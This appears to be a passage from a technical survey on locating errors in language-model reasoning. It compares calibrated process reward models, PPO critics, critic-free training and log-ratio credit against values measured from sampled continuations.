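Park and colleagues put the PRM's score for each problem into this formula. The result averaged 1.04 attempts on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME, regardless of which model would solve the problems, because the PRM's input doesn't identify that model. Llama-3.2-1B, which is right 0.4% of the time on AIME, would need about 1,100 attempts even if all the problems were equally hard for it.

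The Qwen team's PRM overestimates success, so its scores, and the drops between them, can't be read as probabilities of success. This doesn't show that the PRM is bad at finding false steps, because the team trained it to recognise correct steps, and a problem without any solution steps contains no wrong ones.

### Why one curve can't correct every score

The usual remedies for overconfident scores adjust the network's output without changing the network. *Temperature scaling* divides the score's log-odds by a constant. *Isotonic regression* fits a step-shaped curve that never falls, and *histogram binning* replaces each score with the average measured success rate in its bin. Park and colleagues found that these methods helped when a PRM overestimated nearly everything, as it did for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, but typically failed on AIME.

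A single calibration curve can fail because the same raw score can correspond to different success rates on different problem sets. Suppose that prefixes scored 0.9 succeed 75% of the time on MATH problems and 10% of the time on AIME problems. The curve maps 0.9 to one number, so it can't be right for both. Temperature scaling is also limited because it divides log-odds by a positive constant, which never changes their sign. A score above 0.5 therefore stays above 0.5, and no temperature can correct 0.9 to 0.1.

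In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much the same on problems with images. After correction, the average Brier score across four benchmarks was 0.260 with temperature scaling, 0.237 with isotonic regression and 0.279 with histogram binning. With quantile regression, it was 0.167.

### Quantile regression

Quantile regression does better because it retrains part of the PRM, so the correction can depend on the problem and the text so far. Park and colleagues first measured values as above for solutions to 500 MATH training problems. They then gave the PRM three outputs instead of one, to estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, since the true rate should fall below it only one time in ten. Before retraining, all three outputs equal the old score.

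The training loss for the quantile β, with prediction r and measured value p, is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

At β = 0.1, a prediction 0.2 too high adds 0.18 to the loss and one 0.2 too low adds 0.02, so training lowers this output until about a tenth of the measured values lie below it. At β = 0.5, errors of the same size in either direction add equally to the loss. This gives the median, which Park and colleagues use as the corrected score. They adjust only a few weights and fit the correction separately for each solver.

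The repair reduced the ECE in every row of the table, with the largest reductions on AIME, even though the training problems all came from MATH. Some of the AIME results are less impressive than they look. Llama-3.2-1B almost never succeeds there, so a PRM that scored every prefix 0 would also have an ECE of about 0.004. For Llama-3.1-8B, the ECE fell from 0.284 to 0.078, but a version that weights every bin equally fell only from 0.458 to 0.399. The repaired PRM's scores must therefore still have been far off in some of the bins with few prefixes. On problems this hard, those are likely to be the high-scoring bins, where any large drop in score has to start.

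### Optimal transport and BayesianPRM

Quantile regression fits each quantile separately, so its estimate of the 60% quantile can fall below its estimate of the 50% quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid this with *optimal transport*, which turns one distribution into another while minimizing a chosen measure of total movement. For single numbers, when that measure is squared distance, the best map preserves order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution goes to the lowest tenth of the other. They train a network to learn such a map for each prefix from the PRM's internal activations. The map never decreases, so the quantiles can't cross, and users can get any quantile from it without retraining.

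With the Qwen PRM, the new method cut the Brier score by an average of 43.6% on MATH problems and 65.9% on AIME, compared with 24.7% and 46.9% for quantile regression. The comparison favors the new method because Ma and colleagues implemented quantile regression as a single layer on top of stored activations, whereas Park and colleagues also adjusted the network underneath. The MATH figures also include problems from the training set.

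The correction made the *Math-Shepherd* PRM's scores less accurate on AIME, raising the Brier score by an average of 52.2%. For R1-Qwen-7B, it rose from 0.172 to 0.466. Ma and colleagues attribute this to PRMs whose scores rank solutions unreliably, and also mention sensitivity to a change of problems. The second explanation fits this case well, because the PRM mostly underestimated R1-Qwen-7B on MATH problems. A correction learned there would tend to raise the scores, which were already too high on AIME.

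Qiao and colleagues separate two sources of error. If r is the score, q₁ the value for the model that produced the training rollouts and q₂ the value for the model now solving the problem, then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

The first bracket is the PRM's own error, and the second is the difference between the two models' success rates. If a PRM scores a step 0.9, the model that generated its training data would succeed from that step 80% of the time, and the new model would succeed 30% of the time, the total error is 0.6. Of that, 0.1 is the PRM's own error and 0.5 comes from the change of model. More training data from the old model would reduce only the 0.1.

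BayesianPRM attaches 20 small scorers to one network. A second network learns from held-out rollouts how much weight to give each scorer for a given prefix. To counter the mismatch, a final adjustment shifts weight towards the lower scores. If two scorers start with equal weight and give 0.8 and 0.9, the one that gives 0.8 ends up with about seven times the weight of the other. On four benchmarks with images, BayesianPRM had an average Brier score of 0.173 and an ECE of 0.186, compared with 0.209 and 0.257 for a standard PRM.

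The final adjustment uses no information about the new solver. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it only corrects scores downward and works best where overestimation dominates. It can also exaggerate drops in score between steps. Suppose two equally trusted scorers both give 0.80 before a step, and afterwards one still gives 0.80 while the other gives 0.60. The plain average falls by 0.10, but the adjusted score falls by 0.20. The extra 0.10 comes from the scorers' disagreement, not from new evidence that the solution got worse.

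### How a correction moves the blame

The error in a PRM's scores varies, so the drops between scores can be wrong too. If every score were too high by the same amount, the drops would still be right. For example, a correction curve could lower the scores of three successive prefixes of a failed solution by different amounts, which would change the drops between them.

| | First prefix | Second prefix | Third prefix | First drop | Second drop |
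|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Corrected score | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The correction keeps the scores in the same order but moves the largest drop from the second transition to the first. The correction curve is steep for high scores, where it widens a raw difference of 0.15 to 0.40, and shallow for lower ones, where it narrows a difference of 0.25 to 0.10. Overconfident PRMs give scores near 1 to steps with many different success rates, so an early loss can look small in their raw scores. A fixed cut-off of 0.5 finds no wrong step in the raw scores but places the error at the first transition in the corrected ones.

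Even temperature scaling can change which drop is largest. Dividing the log-odds by 3 turns the raw scores into 0.73, 0.61 and 0.52, which makes the first drop slightly larger than the second. On the log-odds scale, the same drop would remain the largest because every drop shrinks by the same factor.

Park and colleagues point out that best-of-N selection needs only the order of the scores, so calibration errors that preserve the order don't matter for choosing between solutions. They kept the original PRM for ranking even after calibrating it. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee good ranking. Before calibration, ReasonEval's scores were closer to the measured success rates than the Qwen PRM's. But when each chose from 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, ReasonEval's choice was right 62.8% of the time, less often than a single random attempt, while the Qwen PRM's was right 86.4% of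 the time.

The corrected scores can put the largest drop in the wrong place, because calibration holds only on average. Of the prefixes with a corrected score of 0.30, a third might have a true value of 0.65 and the rest 0.125. If the second prefix in the table is one of that third and the other two corrected scores are right, the true values are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.20. The largest drop is then between the second and third prefixes, as in the raw scores, and the correction wrongly moved it to between the first and second.

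Scores calibrated on one solver can also misstate how much a mistake hurts another. Suppose a mistake lowers a strong solver's chance of success from 0.80 to 0.75 and a weak solver's from 0.50 to 0.10. Scores calibrated on the strong solver will show a drop of 0.05, even though the weak solver's chance fell by 0.40. Subtracting the average difference between the two solvers' success rates would correct the overall level of the scores, but the drop would still be 0.05 because every score would shift by the same amount.

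### Do better-calibrated scores find the error?

Neither Park and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues tested this. They used the corrected scores to decide how many attempts a problem needs. Park and colleagues' data would allow a first test, because they measured the value after every step of the same solutions. One could check how often the largest drop in score, both before and after correction, comes at the same step as the largest drop in measured value. But with eight rollouts per prefix, the measured drops would often be too noisy to give a clear answer.

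Two of the 2026 studies compare scores with human labels of steps. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained BetaPRM, which predicts a success rate and how reliable that prediction is. If 11 of 16 rollouts succeed, a standard PRM is trained to predict exactly 11/16, while BetaPRM's training treats the count as a noisy estimate of the success rate. Choosing solutions with BetaPRM instead of a standard PRM improved results by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the underlying model. BetaPRM was about as good as standard PRMs at telling correct steps from wrong ones, with differences ranging from −0.6 to +1.2 points.

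Qiao and colleagues repeated the step test with four PRMs built on the same model. They used VisualProcessBench, which has 26,950 human-labelled steps from solutions to problems with images.

| PRM | Average Brier score (lower is better) | F1 on steps (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 62.2 |
| Standard PRM | 0.209 | 59.8 |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 60.8 |
| DreamPRM, which reweights its training data by subject | 0.230 | 60.7 |

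The best-calibrated PRM was also the best at judging steps, but the second-best calibrated was the worst. The differences are small, and BayesianPRM may lead partly because its lower scores are better suited to the cut-off of 0.8 that the test applied to all four PRMs. Each step was also evaluated separately, so the test doesn't measure how often a PRM identifies the first error or how often the largest drop in score falls on it. Qiao and colleagues give one example of such a drop, from 0.977 to 0.041 at the first wrong step.

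Agnihotri and Kapoor tested a calibrated scorer on finding the first error, but it is a kind of judge, not a value function. They gave a language model a new output layer that assigns a probability to each answer to a multiple-choice question, such as which step contains the first error. On ProcessBench it had an F1 of 77.2, compared with 72.2 for the Qwen team's 7B PRM. Probabilities from the same model's ordinary next-token predictions, calibrated with the same labels, had an F1 of 68.2, so calibration doesn't explain the new layer's lead over them.

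## Critics in reinforcement learning, checked against sampled continuations

Calibration compares scores with success rates across many prefixes, but locating a failure depends on how the score changes within one output. Researchers have measured these changes most directly for critics, the value networks that PPO trains alongside a language model. A critic is trained only to predict how often the current policy will succeed from a prefix, so its largest drop should mark the decisive step if any scorer's does.

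### How PPO trains and uses a critic

In each round of PPO, the policy generates a batch of outputs, and a checker gives each one a reward, R. PPO combines the rewards with the critic's estimates to calculate an advantage for every token. It then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely, while limiting how much one update changes their probabilities.

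The critic usually starts as a copy of the language model, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by one that outputs a single number. As with OpenAI's 2021 verifier, training minimises the squared difference between this number and the final result, so every prefix of one output gets the same target. The correct value for each prefix also changes during training, because each update changes the policy and therefore its chance of success from that prefix.

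To calculate advantages, PPO uses generalised advantage estimation, the method that the CoinRun researchers used to find surprising moments. Write V̂ for the critic's estimate and δₜ = V̂(hₜ) − V̂(hₜ₋₁) for its change at step t. At the last step, R takes the place of V̂(hₜ). The estimated advantage of step t is

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count. At λ = 0 only the first term remains, so the advantage is the value drop with its sign reversed, and the critic supplies the whole signal except at the last step. At λ = 1 the intermediate estimates cancel and leave

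Âₜ = R − V̂(hₜ₋₁)

The critic is then only a *baseline*, an expected result to subtract from the actual one. The table shows both settings, and one in between, for the earlier failed five-step solution, assuming a perfect critic.

| Step | Advantage at λ = 1 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct set-up | −0.70 | −0.23 | +0.02 |
| 2. True statement that leads into a dead end | −0.72 | −0.49 | −0.42 |
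| 3. First false statement | −0.30 | −0.15 | −0.02 |
| 4. Builds on the false statement | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.23 |
| 5. Wrong answer | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

At λ = 1, the correct set-up gets almost the same penalty as the step that ruined the solution. This does no lasting harm, because the policy will write the same set-up in other attempts. The set-up gets an advantage of 0.30 in the 72% of those attempts that succeed and −0.70 in the 28% that fail. The average is 0.02, which is the set-up's true advantage.

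A bad critic doesn't spoil this averaging. Its estimate V̂(hₜ₋₁) depends only on the text before step t, so an error in it raises or lowers the advantage of every possible next step by the same amount. Because the probabilities of those steps sum to one, this uniform shift has no effect on average. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) therefore point out in *Le Critique* that at λ = 1 a poorly fitted critic makes training noisier but does not bias it. At a lower λ, training relies more on the critic, so the critic's errors can bias the training signal.

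Most recent work on language models uses λ = 1 or something close to it. But λ usually applies to each token, so even a value slightly below 1 can give distant rewards almost no weight. At λ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of only 0.00004.

### Good on average, poor within a solution

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, checked PPO's critics against measured values. They trained models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH problems, after an extensive search for good PPO settings. At each step of a solution, they sampled 256 continuations and took the share that succeeded as the true value, with a standard error of at most about 0.03.

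For the larger model on MATH, a minority of the critic's estimates were within 0.05 of the measured value at first, rising to about 65% by the end of training. The critic often gave high estimates to prefixes that almost never succeeded and low estimates to prefixes that nearly always did.

In a second test, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the one with the highest measured value. All five steps belong to the same problem, so a critic can't pass this test by recognising which problems are easy. For most of training, the critic did little better than the 20% expected from random guessing, and it improved only slightly towards the end.

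The critic's errors also grew as solutions went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the opening steps resemble text the critic has trained on, which lets it rely on memory, while later steps are more varied. If so, the critic is least reliable late in a long solution, when there have been the most chances to make a mistake.

None of this was visible in the usual check on a critic, *explained variance*. This is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the true values, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 for these critics. A critic can score that well even if its estimate never changes during a solution. Suppose half of the problems have an average value of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, which gives a variance of 0.16 between problems. If values within each problem have a standard deviation of 0.2, they add 0.04. A critic that always outputs the problem's average explains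 0.16 of the total variance of 0.20, or 80%.

Kazemnejad and colleagues then replaced the critic with sampling. Their method, VinePPO, estimates each prefix's value from nine continuations and uses the change in value between neighbouring prefixes as the advantage. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time. This accuracy is possible only because, for most prefixes, continuations either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Nine continuations cannot give an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, since the closest possible success rates are 4/9 and 5/9.

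VinePPO was more accurate than PPO with both models on both sets of problems. On MATH, it reached PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger, despite the extra sampling. This suggests that better credit for individual steps helps training. However, the methods differed both in how they estimated values and in how they calculated credit from them, since PPO used λ = 1 while VinePPO used differences between neighbouring values.

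Sampling can locate a mistake that involves no false equation. In one problem, f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x, and the task is to find g(4). The failed solution begins with a plan to find f(4), but the correct method is to find the x for which f(x) = 4. The measured value falls by 0.6 at the step that states this plan, two steps before the first calculation.

Some measured changes are harder to explain. In a solution that adds 2 to a fraction, the value falls by 0.3 when the solution rewrites 2 as 14/7, then rises by 0.4 when it combines the numerators. Kazemnejad and colleagues consider neither step an error or an insight. With nine continuations on each side of a step, the standard error of the difference can be as large as 0.24, so much of this movement may be noise. Zhang adds that feeding text back into a model may not exactly recreate the state the model was in when it first wrote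 it.

### Training without a critic

Many developers had already stopped using critics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that compares several outputs for the same prompt. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the output gets the same advantage. If two of eight outputs succeed, every token in those two gets a positive advantage, and every token in the other six gets a negative one.

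*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for leaving the critic out of GRPO. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token, because the reward usually arrives only at the last one. But as *ProbePO* (2026) points out, comparing an output's reward with the group's, as GRPO does, doesn't identify where in the output the difference arose.

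Training without a critic can still sort good tokens from bad ones. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) measured the value of individual tokens by sampling 256 continuations with the token in place and 256 from the prefix before it. The gap in value between tokens that training had made more likely and tokens it had made less likely grew with every further update. When a token is equally common in right and wrong attempts, training raises its probability about as often as it lowers it, so the net change falls mainly on tokens that are more common in one group than the other. This sorting takes many attempts and can't be seen in a single output.

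### Does the critic move in the right direction?

In their work on TPPO, Wang and colleagues tested whether critics at least rise and fall with the true value. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with PPO. At five points between updates 100 and 500, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 64 training problems. They measured the true value at nine positions in every solution, from 10% to 90% of the way through, by sampling up to 128 continuations from each.

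Between neighbouring positions, the critic's estimate and the measured value moved in the same direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, excluding intervals with no measured change. At the false claim about the zeros of the sine, the measured value fell by 0.992 while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. At a correct step in a counting problem, the measured value rose by 0.430 while the estimate fell.

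The final figure is based on about 2,000 intervals, so chance doesn't readily explain how low it is. A slow drift could, if the critic's estimates tended to fall as solutions got longer while the measured values tended to rise. The two would then disagree more than half the time. Wang and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

Their remedy uses the fact, mentioned at the beginning, that each token multiplies the odds of success by a ratio of probabilities. To derive this, let a be the next token after the prefix hₜ₋₁, and let all probabilities of a be conditional on that prefix. By Bayes' rule, the chance of success once the policy has written a is

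V(hₜ) = V(hₜ₋₁) · Pr(a | success) / Pr(a)

and the chance of failure is

1 − V(hₜ) = [1 − V(hₜ₋₁)] · Pr(a | failure) / Pr(a)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes Pr(a) and leaves the odds of success on each side. Taking logarithms then turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of V(hₜ) = log-odds of V(hₜ₋₁) + log [Pr(a | success) / Pr(a | failure)]

Suppose the policy writes a certain token next in 20% of the continuations that succeed and 5% of those that fail. That token multiplies the odds of success by four, which raises a value of 0.50 to 0.80. Every token multiplies the odds by such a ratio, so the log-odds at any point are the log-odds for the prompt alone plus one term for each token so far. This assumes a fixed policy, a reward of 0 or 1, and a value strictly between 0 and 1.

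TPPO builds this sum into the critic. The network outputs one number at each position, and the running total, converted from log-odds to a probability, is the estimated value. The critic is trained on the same final outcomes as before. The design doesn't force the numbers to match the true contributions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because a running total can produce any sequence of values between 0 and 1. A single failed output also doesn't indicate where the mistake is. Training on it lowers every contribution, the earliest ones most, because they affect the most later estimates.

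To isolate the effect of the new design, Wang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained three critics on it. Two had the standard design, one trained with squared error and the other with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

| Critic | Direction right, any measured change | Direction right, changes larger than one standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
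| Standard, cross-entropy | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| TPPO, cross-entropy | 52.71% | 53.94% |

Noisy measurements would lower even a perfect critic's score, but they can't be the main problem here, because all three critics remained close to 50% when only the clearer changes counted. TPPO's critic is better than chance, but someone who used it to judge whether a stretch of text had helped or harmed a solution would still be wrong almost half the time. The test is also coarser than attribution requires, because each interval covers a tenth of the solution and the value may fall and recover within it.

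### Why training can improve when location doesn't

Policies trained with the new critic did much better. Average accuracy across seven sets of maths problems rose from 34.6% with PPO to 41.6% with TPPO for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Despite these gains, the critic's accuracy on direction gives little evidence that it had learned where solutions go wrong.

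The main training runs used λ = 1, where the critic is a baseline. A baseline is useful when it estimates the general chance of success well, because this reduces the noise in each update. TPPO's critic did so, with estimates closer to the measured values than PPO's at every position tested on AIME problems. Wang and colleagues argue that changes in the estimate matter even at λ = 1, because the advantages of two neighbouring tokens differ by exactly the change in the estimate from one to the next. That is true within one output, but over many outputs, errors in those changes add noise and cancel on average, for the reason given earlier.

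Wang and colleagues also report that the sign of TPPO's advantages agreed with a reference built from measured values 15 to 20 points more often than the sign of PPO's. At λ = 1, this is weak evidence of better credit assignment, because the sign gives almost no information about where an output went wrong. For any estimate strictly between 0 and 1, R − V̂ is positive throughout every successful output and negative throughout every failed one. An advantage's sign can therefore differ from the reference's only where the measured value is exactly 0 or 1, or where the critic's estimate lies outside that range, which is possible for the standard critic but not for TPPO's.

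*Le Critique* provides a clearer example of a training gain that did not come from locating errors. Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic information the policy lacked, such as the correct answer or the completed Sudoku grid, and kept λ at 1. The policies trained better on all four tasks, most of all on Sudoku. They state that the extra information could affect the policy only by reducing the noise from the baseline.

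GRPO gives every token in an output the same credit, so it has no information about where the output went wrong. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it still beat PPO, whose critic had poor information about this, by about one point with each model.

Changes in a critic's values can usefully guide training without being reliable in any one case. Suppose a critic gets the direction of a certain kind of step right 52.71% of the time, as TPPO's did overall, and the training data contain 1,000 such steps. If its errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that most of its estimates are right. Training can use all 1,000 estimates, but someone who wants to know why one particular output failed has only one, which is barely better than a coin toss. A gain in training is therefore not evidence that the critic's largest drop falls where the output went wrong.

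### Critics that reason before they score

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) investigated why the critics were inaccurate. They trained one-pass critics, which read a prefix and immediately output a number, to estimate the values of a fixed 8-billion-parameter policy. They tested critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, training each size with ten different random seeds. Larger critics were no more accurate than smaller ones, and results at every size varied sharply with the seed.

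Shan and colleagues explain this using complexity theory. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the size of the input, and some of them seem to require many steps in sequence. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, has a fixed number of layers, so under standard assumptions about its numerical precision, it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass. Most theorists believe TC⁰ is smaller than P. Earlier work had constructed decision problems whose value functions are as hard to compute as any problem in P. If the two classes differ, no one-pass critic can compute those values exactly, however many parameters it has. A model that writes out intermediate reasoning gets more sequential steps and can in principle solve any problem in P.

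The argument shows that some value functions are out of reach, but it doesn't show that the values of partial maths solutions are among them. It also concerns exact values in the worst case, whereas a critic needs good approximations on typical text. The theorem allows the reasoning to grow with the problem, while Shan and colleagues' critic writes about 300 tokens, a limit they acknowledge. Their scaling result is consistent with the theory, but noisy outcome labels could also stop larger critics from improving.

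GenAC, the paper's own critic, reasons in words and then gives a score from 0 to 10, which is converted to a probability. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent success rate. At every size, it estimated values more accurately than a one-pass critic, and larger versions were more accurate. On problems like those in training, its mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for the one-pass critic. Its typical error was therefore still about 0.23, though part of that comes from measuring each value with only 16 continuations.

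A capable language model is not necessarily a good critic. GPT-5, given the same prompt without further training, had a mean squared error of 0.129. Even a model that can follow the mathematics may not accurately predict how often an 8-billion-parameter policy would recover from a given mistake.

To test ranking, Shan and colleagues sampled eight possible next segments for each of 1,024 problems and measured each segment's value with 32 continuations. They then checked how often a critic gave its highest score to the best segment.

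| Candidates | Random choice | One-pass critic | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

The one-pass critic did better here than PPO's critic did in *VinePPO*, perhaps because the policy wasn't changing while the critic learned. GenAC was clearly better still, but it missed the best of eight candidates two times out of three. Thirty-two continuations can't reliably separate candidates with nearly equal values, so some of those misses are harmless or spurious, and even an ideal critic would score below 1.

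GenAC's gain in training was modest. It averaged 51.9% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 50.9% for PPO with a pretrained one-pass critic (averaged over three runs) and 50.0% for GRPO. GenAC's figure comes from a single run, and each round of its training took about twice the computation of PPO. Its critic ranked steps much better than TPPO's, which was barely above chance on direction, yet GenAC's gain was one point, compared with seven and eight for TPPO. The experiments use different data, baselines and tests, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but they show no sign of growing with a critic's ability to tell good steps from bad.

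In one example, GenAC scored a correct prefix 0.6, then lowered the score to 0.1 when the solution rejected a valid answer. Its written reasoning identified the misconception, so a critic like this can provide some of the explanation that a score alone lacks. However, its scale is too coarse to register a change much smaller than 0.1, and because it scores each prefix separately, two scores can differ only because its reasoning varied.

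### Showing the critic other attempts

Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* that the main problem with critics is missing information. Valuing a prefix requires information about what a correct answer looks like and how the policy tends to continue. They therefore gave their critic up to about 30 other attempts at the same problem, each marked right or wrong. The share marked right gives an estimate of the value of the prompt alone, and the critic can compare a partial solution with similar passages in the other attempts. Each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the critic's prediction loss by about 10%.

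This critic still works in one pass, so its success suggests that limited expressive power isn't the only obstacle, or even the main one. But the critic is given finished attempts, which spare it some of the work of solving the problem.

To test individual prefixes, Manvi and colleagues took nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 solutions and sampled eight continuations from each point. The table shows the squared error in each third of the solutions.

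| Critic | First third | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without other attempts | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| With other attempts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The other attempts cut the error by more than half in every third of the solution. But the ordinary critic was a weak baseline, because always guessing 0.5 would keep the squared error at or below 0.25. The better critic's squared error of 0.12 in the middle of a solution corresponds to a typical error of about 0.35, only part of which is measurement noise. An error that large can hide a serious mistake or suggest one that isn't there. The test was also small, with 48 prefixes in each third.

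Manvi and colleagues then used the critics to train a policy at λ = 0, where changes in the critic's estimate are almost the entire training signal. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2025, where the untrained policy scored 9.48% and the policy trained with GRPO scored 18.96%.

| Critic | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Without other attempts | 17.29% | 11.46% |
| With other attempts | 16.56% | 29.27% |

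This result is much better evidence about location than a gain at λ = 1. If the changes in the estimate had been mostly noise, training on them alone should have failed, as it nearly did with the ordinary critic. The improved critic's changes must therefore contain information about which tokens help. The same pattern appeared on three other sets of problems.

We don't know how often those changes are right in a single output, because the policy learned from 1,024 outputs and errors could average out across them. The comparison with GRPO is also uneven, because the critic could use the results of many other attempts at each problem. Manvi and colleagues attribute the similar results at λ = 0.99 to the signal coming mainly from the final reward. But if λ applies to each token, as their formula indicates, that setting gives the final reward almost no weight at most positions in outputs of thousands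 of tokens. All the experiments used one 1.7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with a critic that stayed fixed while the policy trained.

Four coloured solutions illustrate where the estimates change. In one failed solution, the estimate drops where the wrong formula for counting permutations is chosen. In another, it drops at a line that sets cos β − sin β equal to 1/2, when the correct value is 0. Both drops occur at real errors, before the final answer. As with OpenAI's coloured solutions from 2021, these are selected examples, and Manvi and colleagues give no sampled continuations to confirm the drops.

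### Why the critic must not know the outcome

Even if seeing other attempts helps a critic, Manvi and colleagues show why it should not also see how the present attempt ended. A critic learns to predict the average outcome given its input. If the input reveals whether the output succeeded, that average is 1 at every prefix of a successful output and 0 at every prefix of a failed one. The critic's predictions are then perfect, but they never change within an output.

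In Manvi and colleagues' experiment, a critic that saw the whole output and its reward reached a training loss of zero, but its estimates for individual tokens had zero correlation with those of their own critic, which saw other attempts. The correlation was 0.569 for a critic with no extra information and 0.704 for one that saw the correct answer to the problem. These correlations measure agreement with their own critic, which is imperfect, rather than with sampled continuations. The zero correlation can be predicted without the experiment, since an estimate that is constant within an output can't follow changes in value there.

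Anyone explaining a failure already knows that the output failed, and can easily pass that knowledge to the scorer. A judge can use it, because a judge looks for a mistake in the text. But a value function must estimate the value of each prefix as if the rest were still unwritten, so it should not be given the outcome. It may be given the correct answer or independent attempts at the same problem, since neither depends on how the policy continued from that prefix.

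## Credit read from the model's own probabilities

Some researchers argue that a separate critic is unnecessary because reinforcement learning leaves the same information in the language model's own probabilities. They extract this information by comparing the trained model with a *reference model*, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. If the trained model gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does, training has discouraged that token in that context, so the token might be to blame when the output fails.

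### Why a log ratio can be an advantage

In many forms of reinforcement learning, the policy pays a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For writing token a after prefix h, the penalty is

β log [π(a|h) / π_ref(a|h)]

where π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy's task is to maximise its expected reward minus these penalties. Let V\*(h) be the most that any policy can expect from prefix h onward. Let Q(h, a) be the most it can expect if the next token is a, leaving out the penalty for a itself. The best policy then chooses its probabilities at h to maximise

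Σₐ π(a|h) · {Q(h, a) − β log [π(a|h) / π_ref(a|h)]}

The solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential factor:

π\*(a|h) = π_ref(a|h) · exp(Q(h, a)/β) / Z(h)

Z(h) makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting the solution into the sum gives V\*(h) = β log Z(h), and taking the logarithm of the solution then gives

β log [π\*(a|h) / π_ref(a|h)] = Q(h, a) − V\*(h)

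The right-hand side is an advantage, so the log ratio is that advantage divided by the constant β. The derivation assumes that the trained policy is optimal for the penalised reward and that the reference model is the one used in the penalty.

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) developed this reading in *From r to Q* while studying direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They concluded that a language model is always optimal for *some* reward function. This is true even of a badly trained model, because we can choose a reward function to fit whatever the model does. We can read the model's log ratios as blame only if it is optimal for the particular reward that represents success.

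For ordinary text, the advantages in an output also add up. *2D-DPO* (2024) derives the total, which for a final reward R is

β · (sum of the log ratios) = R − V\*(h₀)

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, used this kind of sum to build a PRM without step labels. They defined a solution's score as the log ratio of its probabilities under two models, and trained one of the models so that the score predicted whether the final answer was right. Each step's score is its part of the sum. These *implicit PRMs* did better than the baselines on MATH problems, and further training on *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels did not improve them. The models may have already learned from the outcome labels what they could have learned from the step labels, or the step labels, which came from rollouts and were noisy, may have had little to add.

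### The ideal log ratio is not the value drop

Even if both assumptions hold, V\* differs from the value used so far, which is the success rate of the policy that wrote the output. For text that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, we can work out the difference. The optimal policy draws on the same outputs as the reference model, but makes every successful one e^(1/β) times as likely relative to the failed ones. If the reference model's success rate is p before a step and p′ after it, the step's log ratio is therefore

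log { [1 + p′(e^(1/β) − 1)] / [1 + p(e^(1/β) − 1)] }

So an ideal log ratio reflects the *reference* model's chances of success. A mistake that the trained model has learned to repair can still score very low if the reference model could not have repaired it.

The penalty's strength also affects which step scores lowest. Suppose the values in the five-step example are the reference model's success rates.

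| Step | Success rate before and after | Log ratio at β = 1 | Log ratio at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct set-up | 0.70 → 0.72 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 2. True statement that leads into a dead end | 0.72 → 0.30 | −0.39 | −0.88 |
| 3. First false statement | 0.30 → 0.28 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| 4. Builds on the false statement | 0.28 → 0.05 | −0.31 | −1.72 |
| 5. Wrong answer | 0.05 → 0 | −0.08 | −7.01 |

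With the strong penalty, the lowest score is at step 2, as it is for the value drop. With the weak penalty, it is at the final answer, which the reader already knows is wrong. The constant β therefore affects which step scores lowest, not just the scale of the scores.

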